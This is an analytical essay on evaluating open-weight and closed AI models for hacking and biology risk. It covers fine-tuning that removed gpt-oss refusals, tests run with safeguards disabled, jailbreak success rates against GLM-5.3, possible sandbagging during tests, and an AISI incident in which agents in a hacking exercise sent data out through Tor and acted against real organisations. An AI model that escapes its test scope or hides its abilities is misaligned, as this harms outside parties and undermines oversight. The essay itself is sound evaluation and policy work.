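A determined attacker might do more than remove a model's refusals. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that malicious users could enhance the model's harmful capabilities, so a rigorous assessment should cover the changes they could feasibly make. OpenAI wanted to know whether such changes could bring the model to the level it calls "High", which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help creating a known biological threat.

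In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialised data and has millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's staff played this role using the company's best reinforcement learning methods, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores.

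The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero while maintaining its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialised questions, including some that involved finding errors another model had inserted into laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges.

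The biology training had a large effect, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified one beat the human experts. Someone who saw only that zero could have mistaken refusal for ignorance. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored slightly higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In SecureBio's tests, the two models scored about the same on average.

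Training on hacking hardly improved the model's performance. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches. The modified model still performed worse than o3, and neither could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either subject, and the results contributed to the decision to release it. This test was much more demanding than checking whether the released model refused. The negative result is more convincing because few attackers could match OpenAI's knowledge of how to train its own model. But OpenAI had an interest in finding the model safe enough to release, and it chose most of the tests itself. A government institute would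 be more independent, but it would need similar training software and a comparable budget to repeat the work.

### A hardened network with no planted way in

Institutes also test closed models without safeguards. American companies have voluntarily agreed to supply CAISI with models, and have done so with the safeguards reduced or removed. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AISI, reports that two OpenAI models, tested with their safeguards against hacking turned off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help.

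Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network, called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The institute built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, this one had no deliberate weak path for models to find.

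| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded twelve times in a row. It might still fail sometimes, but if its true success rate were below about 78%, a streak like that would happen less than one time in twenty. The institute also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier networks.

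According to OpenAI, both models have crossed its "Critical" threshold for hacking, and AISI thought that its own results supported this rating. A model can meet this threshold by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is a good test of this, though a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, and nobody was defending the network while they worked. The results show that the models can get through a well-secured network if nobody interferes, which is alarming, but a company's security staff might notice an intruder during those 15 hours.

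AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on. An ordinary customer could not get GPT-6.2 Astra to do the same just by asking. The results are more relevant to what could happen if someone stole the weights, found a strong enough jailbreak or published an open-weight model of equal ability.

### Publishing results from before and after

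Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should test and report on their models both before and after applying safeguards. The two sets of results together support different decisions:

| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release, but the next model will need better safeguards |
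| Dangerous capability found | May be safe as a closed model; the weights should stay private | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

For someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the model's row matters far more than its column, because users can move it from the left column to the right.

When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025, few gave both sets of results. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Anthropic reported on a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused, while Google's results for Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Meta summarised its work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from Llama 3.1 in one sentence and did not make clear which version it had tested. Outside testers, including the British institute in its first published round, mostly examined versions with the safeguards on, possibly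 because they could not get the others. So the third step of the argument was more accurate then than it is now.

Bowen and colleagues want to require companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies. The public would at least learn whether the model crossed particular thresholds, though not necessarily the full details, which might help attackers.

Removing a model's safeguards can be difficult. Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse requests at the same time, so a version without safeguards may never have existed and they have to make one. That version may still refuse some requests, as Meta's models did in hacking tests it described as "without guardrails". If a model could solve 70% of a set of tasks but refused a fifth of them at random, it would score only 56%. An institute should therefore check how often a supposedly unrestricted model refuses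 before trusting a low score.

### Why testers may find too little

Even when a model no longer refuses any request, a test shows only what the testers managed to get it to do. Bowen and colleagues therefore treat test results as lower bounds on the danger, both before and after safeguards are added.

One reason is that testers may stop too soon. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

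1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's easier network, The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, the chance of it failing every time was 34% with three attempts and about 3% with ten. After three failures, testers who stopped there might have told the government that no model could complete the network yet.

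Attackers can sometimes make many more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking challenges. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer could make that many tries unnoticed, but attacking a live system would probably set off alarms long before then.

Limits on how much computing a model may use have a similar effect. In February 2026, the British institute estimated that the length of hacking task models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. The February estimate allowed models 2.5 million tokens, while on The Last Ones the institute allowed some models up to 100 million, or 40 times as many. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models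 then surpassed the projections. Much of that error came from failing to foresee better models, but a low token limit can also hide what an existing model can do.

Later users may also have better tools and data. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss fairly simple agent software and wrote that more elaborate software could improve its results. The improvement could be quite large, because many of the model's hacking failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. They also wrote that an attacker might gain something by restoring the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. This gain would probably be small, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been filtered in the same way.

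FAR.AI's safety gap has the same weakness. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) notes that its software offers only two ways of removing safeguards and that its small datasets may not fully reveal how helpful a model could be.

A model might also perform below its ability when it detects signs of a test. Training it to succeed at the test tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, should reduce this problem, because the training rewards better performance. The model could still underperform, particularly on abilities that the training tasks don't cover.

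Underestimation matters most for open-weight models, because one that passed every test in 2025 is still available to people with the tools of 2026.

### What a release adds

Whether releasing a model makes the world much more dangerous depends on marginal risk, the risk the release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already allow. A high score on a dangerous task doesn't by itself mean that this risk is large.

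Suppose a new open-weight model, with its refusals removed, can solve 60% of the laboratory problems that would hold up a novice trying to grow a pathogen. It adds little to what the novice could already do if an older model that anyone can download solves 58%, but a great deal if the best alternative solves only 20%. The capability evaluation gives 60% in both cases, so an institute also has to test the alternatives.

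OpenAI used this comparison to help justify releasing gpt-oss. On most of its biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The comparison was fairly cautious, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model to be dangerous and tested the rivals without such training. The rivals would probably have come closer if they had been fine-tuned the same way.

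The added risk was still above zero. In SecureBio's tests, the modified gpt-oss scored about three to five percentage points higher than a DeepSeek model with web access. Even before modification, gpt-oss clearly beat the other open-weight models on laboratory troubleshooting questions that experts had written from unpublished procedures. That test deserves more weight than most because search engines do not provide troubleshooting help of this kind.

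Small additions can also accumulate. If the best open-weight model solves 20% of the problems and each new release adds three percentage points, ten releases bring the figure to 50%, though every developer could truthfully say that its model added little. Wallace and colleagues recognised this and recommended considering absolute risk as well.

The choice of comparison can also change the answer. OpenAI compared gpt-oss in biology with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. This set an upper limit on what an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. But an attacker who cannot get past o3's safeguards gets much less help from o3, and so gains more from an open-weight model of similar ability. The marginal risk of releasing an open-weight model therefore rises as companies improve the safeguards on equally capable closed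 models.

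## How much warning a test gives before a capability spreads

When an institute finds a dangerous capability in a closed model, defenders have some warning time before the capability spreads in open-weight models without working safeguards. For hacking, this has recently been about three to seven months. That is long enough for a company to tighten its network security, but much too short for programmers to repair thousands of flaws in widely used software.

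Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed one *L* months after the closed model's release, and the institute reports its finding *r* months after that release. The warning time is then

*W* = *L* − *r*.

If *L* is six months and the institute's reporting time, *r*, is one month, defenders have five months of warning. An institute that tests before release can reduce *r* to zero or less. The formula assumes the closed model's safeguards hold in the meantime. If someone steals the weights or keeps a good jailbreak secret, some attackers get the capability sooner.

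A test can therefore be useful even when users can remove a model's safeguards, but only if the finding comes before the capability spreads and defenders can use the time in between.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, made its model Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

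The first test, ExploitBench, covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. The model is scored on how many of 16 milestones it reaches, from triggering a crash to "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any code they choose on the target.

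Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test was The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview had completed in April. It has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which the British institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attacker has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and copy out data. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. The later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out, so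 step 17 is less than halfway through the work.

In one of its ten attempts, though, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker to find.

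Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network, so the testers did not have to remove them. The safeguards around the American models were switched off for the comparison. The institutes called the results preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their tests, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone.

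The results were partly good news, because Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking. Moonshot had described its performance as close to theirs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* that he suspected Moonshot had tuned the model to do well on popular tests (Clark, 2026). A government that had relied on Moonshot's own account might have thought it had less time to prepare than it did.

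### What people did afterwards

Moonshot released the weights, and there is no sign that the assessment changed its plans. The licence lets people use, modify and share the model. According to TechInformed, some businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and large products must display its branding. These terms protect Moonshot's business and would not deter someone who wanted to use the model for crime.

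The model's size is more of an obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would need 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, so most attackers would have to rent servers or use a hosting company.

Much of the political reaction was about the model being Chinese. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), published the day after the assessment, noted reports that the American administration was considering a ban on Chinese models. It also described threats of sanctions over the alleged theft of intellectual property. A ban might reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese models, but a criminal would ignore it. Chatham House advised Britain not to copy such restrictions, partly because small British companies need cheap models. It also advised Britain to use the AI Security Institute's skill in testing.

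TechInformed directed organisations interested in the AI model Kimi K3 to guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The guidance recommends giving AI agents as little access as possible, issuing them temporary passwords and naming someone who can stop them. These measures protect an organisation from its own agents but do little against an attacker who uses the same model.

The AI Security Institute had planned to test Kimi K3 further once the weights were public, but by the end of October 2026 its blog listed no such test. The July assessment gave defenders only four days, enough to read the results and perhaps install some overdue updates. The test of Mythos Preview in April had given them a more useful warning.

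### From Mythos Preview to Kimi K3

The institutes used the same 32-step network in both tests and gave each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the network. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available 100 days later, and its weights were due by day 111. Defenders therefore had a little over three months after the April result before criminals could download a model that sometimes completed the network.

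This is a rough measure because Kimi K3 succeeded once in only ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate was 10%, Kimi K3 had about a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts, which would have made the lag look longer.

Kimi K3 had not really caught up with Mythos Preview either, which completed the network in three of its ten attempts and reached step 22 on average. The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded six times in ten. Kimi K3's average progress was closest to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which reached step 16. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about five months before Kimi K3 came out.

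The relevant lag depends on the attacker. Someone who breaks into companies at random can tolerate nine failures for every success, so the lag for them is about 100 days. Five months is the better estimate for someone targeting one particular company, who would care more about reliability because the first failed attempt might alert its security staff.

### How far behind open-weight models are

A single network is a narrow basis for estimating the lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published shortly before the Kimi K3 assessment, used 70 short hacking tasks as well as AISI's simulated networks. The institute compared each open-weight model's release date with that of the closed model with the most similar results. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was released about four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far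 as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier.

The institute therefore estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind. Its unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025 had put them six to ten months behind. The gap seems to have narrowed, but the newer estimate is based on only two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The institute gives less weight to the comparison on simulated networks because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

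CAISI combines results from many tests into one ability score. Its scale works like the ratings of chess players. If a model has ability *a* and a task has difficulty *d*, the probability *P* that the model solves the task is given by

*P* ÷ (1 − *P*) = 10<sup>(*a* − *d*)/400</sup>.

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and a model rated 400 points higher has a 91% chance. To estimate how far a model lags behind the best American models, CAISI looks for the date when they had the same score.

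CAISI (2026) used this method to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April, across five subjects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability, but similar to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, matched the hacking score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

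| Open-weight model | Who tested it | What they measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subjects combined | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | About 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All subjects combined | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | The Last Ones | Almost 7 |
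| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Hacking, several tests combined | 6 to 7 |

The two institutes used largely different tests, yet both matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to Opus 4.6's, which makes that estimate more believable. For both models the institutes compared, the lag was shorter on isolated hacking tasks than across all subjects, so a government that planned its cyber defences around the eight-month figure for DeepSeek would probably have prepared too slowly.

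The institutes' estimates may also be too long because CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, although users can easily remove them. This probably made little difference to the hacking scores, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI used to check for refusals. It did refuse most requests that openly stated a criminal purpose.

Capabilities also get cheaper as they spread. AISI calculated that a full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model is worse at the task, but an attacker could run about 70 attempts with it for the cost of one with Opus.

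### GLM-5.3 and the limits of forecasting

The good news about Kimi K3 did not last long. On 14 August, two months after GLM-5.2, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Both models used the same base model, and all the improvement came from further training. The company wrote on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability had developed faster than it expected and that scores on tests of exploit writing had more than doubled.

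eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench by Z.ai's own count, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Scores vary slightly between testers, and CAISI's own figure for GLM-5.2 rose from 21% to 24% between its two July reports. Still, GLM-5.3 seems to have come close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits about four months after Anthropic announced that model.

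Anthropic's own tests, described in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026), support this. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if people think rival models are dangerous, but CAISI reached a compatible conclusion on 17 September, when it called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

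GLM-5.3 had more difficulty with longer attacks. The security company Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This may explain why the lag Epoch AI reports, six to seven months, is longer than the gap in exploit writing. A model can catch up on one skill well before the others, so institutes should report the lag for each skill separately.

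Z.ai voluntarily gave defenders a little time before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold them back for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai tested the model with selected security partners during that time. Z.ai then published the weights on 25 August, three days early according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

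CAISI's assessment came 23 days after that. For GLM-5.2, it had published its findings 31 days after the weights were released. Anyone could have downloaded the models by then, so the reports gave no advance warning. They were still useful because defenders could learn from them what attackers already had. To get advance warning, a government has to look at tests of closed models and estimate how long open models will take to match them.

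GPT-6 Astra completed the institute's hardest network, Zero Energy, with the model's safeguards off, and OpenAI published its safety results for the model in September 2026. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, one that can do the same would appear between about January and April 2027, though this forecast could easily be wrong by several months. When AISI published its estimate in July, it cautioned that the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 came close to matching one of them on exploit writing.

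### Using the time

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made the best-known case for using this interval, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). Once the leading companies achieve a capability, reproducing it gets cheaper for other developers, so it will eventually be widely available. Preventing this would take increasingly intrusive control over computing and research. Toner would rather governments used the buffer to make society harder to attack.

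Clark, who works in the industry, similarly writes that most AI policy relies on a few companies' control over their models, and that open weights remove this control. Defences outside the model do not depend on that control.

The clearest example is repairing software. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues write that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Once people install the repair for a flaw, no later model, with or without safeguards, can exploit that flaw on their systems.

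However, this head start came from Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, which it would probably have made without a government test. The institute contributed by independently checking the company's claims and comparing its model with others. A government asked to spend money on defence has good reason to want that check, because an AI company can gain from exaggerating how powerful its model is. An institute also has more incentive than any company to measure how quickly competitors' open-weight models are catching up.

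A published patch can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was and they can exploit that flaw against anyone who has not yet updated. ExploitBench recreates this situation by giving the model both the vulnerable software and the patch. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, which suggested that users still had some time to update Chrome. The leading closed models succeeded on about half of them, which was a warning that this would change. An organisation that takes a month to install updates could respond by cutting that to a few days.

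Organisations can make their networks harder to attack without finding every flaw in them. AISI advises them to install security updates, limit who can access what, configure systems securely and keep thorough records of activity. The NCSC also recommends using AI for defence. These measures help whichever model the attacker uses, and many can be put in place in weeks rather than years. The Last Ones is the kind of poorly defended network that they improve, so the results on it are a reason to adopt them quickly. The measures may be much less effective against the next generation of models, since GPT-6 Astra broke into a well-secured but unguarded network.

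One of the main defences against biological weapons is screening orders for DNA. Someone who wants to make a virus without a sample of it can order pieces of its genetic material from companies that manufacture DNA. A company can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. These checks apply whether the customer got the instructions from a closed model, a modified open-weight model or a textbook. But a customer whom one company refuses can try a less careful one, and might also disguise the order, possibly with help from an AI model.

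A government could use a warning about biology to make screening compulsory or to pay for better screening software. It may have as little time to act as it would for hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an evaluation by the organisation SaferAI that put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the best closed models on biology. CAISI found that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is better evidence of how readily GLM-5.2 helps than of how useful its help would be.

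### When repairs take longer than the warning

The strongest objection to Toner's approach is that defenders cannot adapt quickly enough. The security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

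Project Glasswing had then been running for about seven months, so maintainers were completing roughly 31 recorded fixes a month. To clear the other 4,866 within six months, they would have to complete

4,866 ÷ 6 ≈ 811

a month, or about 26 times as many. The calculation is crude. Many reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the list. But even if the true number of fixes were five times as high, most of the flaws would still be open when a comparable open-weight model arrived. Users would then need more time to install the repairs.

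The number of reports is also growing. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity, in 269 software projects, an average of nine each. Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. Volunteers maintain many such projects in their spare time, and they have to confirm each report, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything else.

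This objection is right about the total but too pessimistic about what a few months can achieve. A flaw that lets a stranger take over a web server matters far more than one that crashes a rarely used program, so maintainers can prevent a good deal of harm by fixing a few hundred of the worst flaws first. Companies can also disconnect vulnerable machines from the internet or restrict access to them until a fix is available. Both responses depend on knowing which flaws attackers will soon be able to exploit, which a capability evaluation can help to show.

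The maintainers already know about most of these flaws but do not have enough people to fix them. At the current rate, an extra month of notice would allow about 31 more recorded fixes, so governments would probably gain more by paying for maintenance than by getting test results slightly sooner.

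## Whether institutes get access and whether their findings bind anyone

To give early warning, an institute has to see a dangerous model before its capabilities spread, and then tell people what it found. No law in Britain or the United States guarantees that an institute can do either. Companies provide access to their models voluntarily, and in 2026 the White House reportedly told the American institute to pause its public reports and asked two companies not to give the British institute access to new models.

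Neither institute can delay or change a release, so the fourth step of the argument, that institutes have no power over what happens after release, is true of both. It is less true of the EU's AI Office, which can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The argument also leaves out the powers to see a model early and to publish the results, and these powers matter more for giving warning.

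| | See a model before release | Publish findings | Delay or change a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institute | By agreement with five companies | Yes, but the White House can intervene | No |
| UK institute | If the company agrees | Yes | No |
| EU AI Office | Gets notice of the largest models but has no general right to test them first | Within confidentiality rules | Can require changes, restriction or withdrawal once a model is on the EU market |

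### The American agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with CAISI, the American institute, since 2024. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to match its new instructions from the commerce secretary, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them "ongoing".

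The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, in classified facilities if necessary, with staff from other agencies taking part. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

Each company decides what to do with the results. NIST lists "driving voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements. Meta, long the best-known American publisher of open-weight models, is not one of the five companies.

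### The June order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the order lets a developer ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, based on a classified test of the model's hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days.

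Every part of this is voluntary for the developer. The order states that it gives no power to license models or require approval before release. It also sets no deadline for the NSA's answer and promises developers the test results only "as appropriate".

The order reduced the American institute's influence. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work, while the Department of Commerce, acting through NIST, is only consulted. The classified test covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous only because of its biology knowledge would not qualify.

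The American government can restrict a closed model, but not through the order or the institute. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off all access to certain models because it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals. The restriction was probably imposed through the "letter imposing export controls" mentioned in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). So the government can get a closed model withdrawn very quickly. WSGR Data Advisor considers any covered frontier model a strong candidate for export controls. That could discourage developers from asking the NSA for a decision, since they might lose their foreign customers as a result.

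The order also lets findings bind someone other than the developer. It tells CISA to issue directives that speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, which federal agencies must obey. A test showing that models can exploit a certain kind of flaw could therefore lead CISA to set agencies a binding deadline for fixing it. Outside government, the order sets up a voluntary clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. This could help with the backlog of repairs, but it will achieve little if maintainers still lack the staff to write patches.

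Officials finished the testing framework by the August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but it was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The administration later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement the two sides had reached that month (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them, but secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify and prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good.

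### Whether the American institute stopped publishing

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order (relayed in Gil, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, 2026). In November the Associated Press wrote that the institute "has stopped publishing its research" (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

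NIST's list of the institute's releases contradicts the broader claim. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September. Since then, under its new name, it has issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring "uplift", which is how much a model improves a person's performance at a task.

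However, all three assessments were of Chinese models. The latest item on the list devoted to testing an American model seems to be a joint exercise with the British institute in late 2024. The pause therefore probably applies to American models, about which the institute was already publishing very little. By May, it had completed more than 40 evaluations and published only a handful.

This is a poor arrangement for warning the public, because the earliest signs of a new capability come from closed American models. Some of that information still became public, because the Kimi K3 assessment included average scores for the leading American models. Agencies with access to the classified results presumably know much more, so the secrecy harms hospitals, businesses and software maintainers more than the government.

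The institute is also short of money and leadership. Its budget is $10 million a year, according to ABC News, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired and dismissed one director within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after roughly three months, as The Next Web reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST is now also the acting director.

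In October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and money. Both could happen, but influence inside the White House would not help outside readers judge whether a published finding is complete.

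### How Britain lost access and got it back

The British institute has always depended on companies' goodwill, and in September 2026 it became clear that it also depends on the American government's. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and a senior official added that the policy applied "because they're American companies". Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg.

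Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and offered it only to American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September, were also affected.

The consequences differed between these models. Once a company puts a model on sale, an institute can buy access like any other customer and try to jailbreak it, but it loses the time before release and the version without safeguards. The British institute couldn't buy access to Mythos 5.1 at all.

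The American request had a reasonable basis. If a new model can find flaws in government systems, the government would like to fix them before more people have the model. But Britain also has systems to protect, and an American review of up to 30 days would use up a good part of only a few months of warning.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that neither company nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. The British institute's later work is consistent with the report. On 1 December AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network. It tested the models with their safeguards against hacking disabled, which required OpenAI's help. The results do not establish whether the institute had either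 model before its release. They cover only OpenAI's models, but AISI expects to test other companies' models later.

Britain therefore seems to have lost and regained its access within a few weeks, without either country changing a law.

### The incident in Britain's own tests

The British institute could not have made full use of the new models that September anyway, because it had paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 28 July its security staff had noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, explains that AI agents attempting a hacking exercise had begun to act against real people and organisations.

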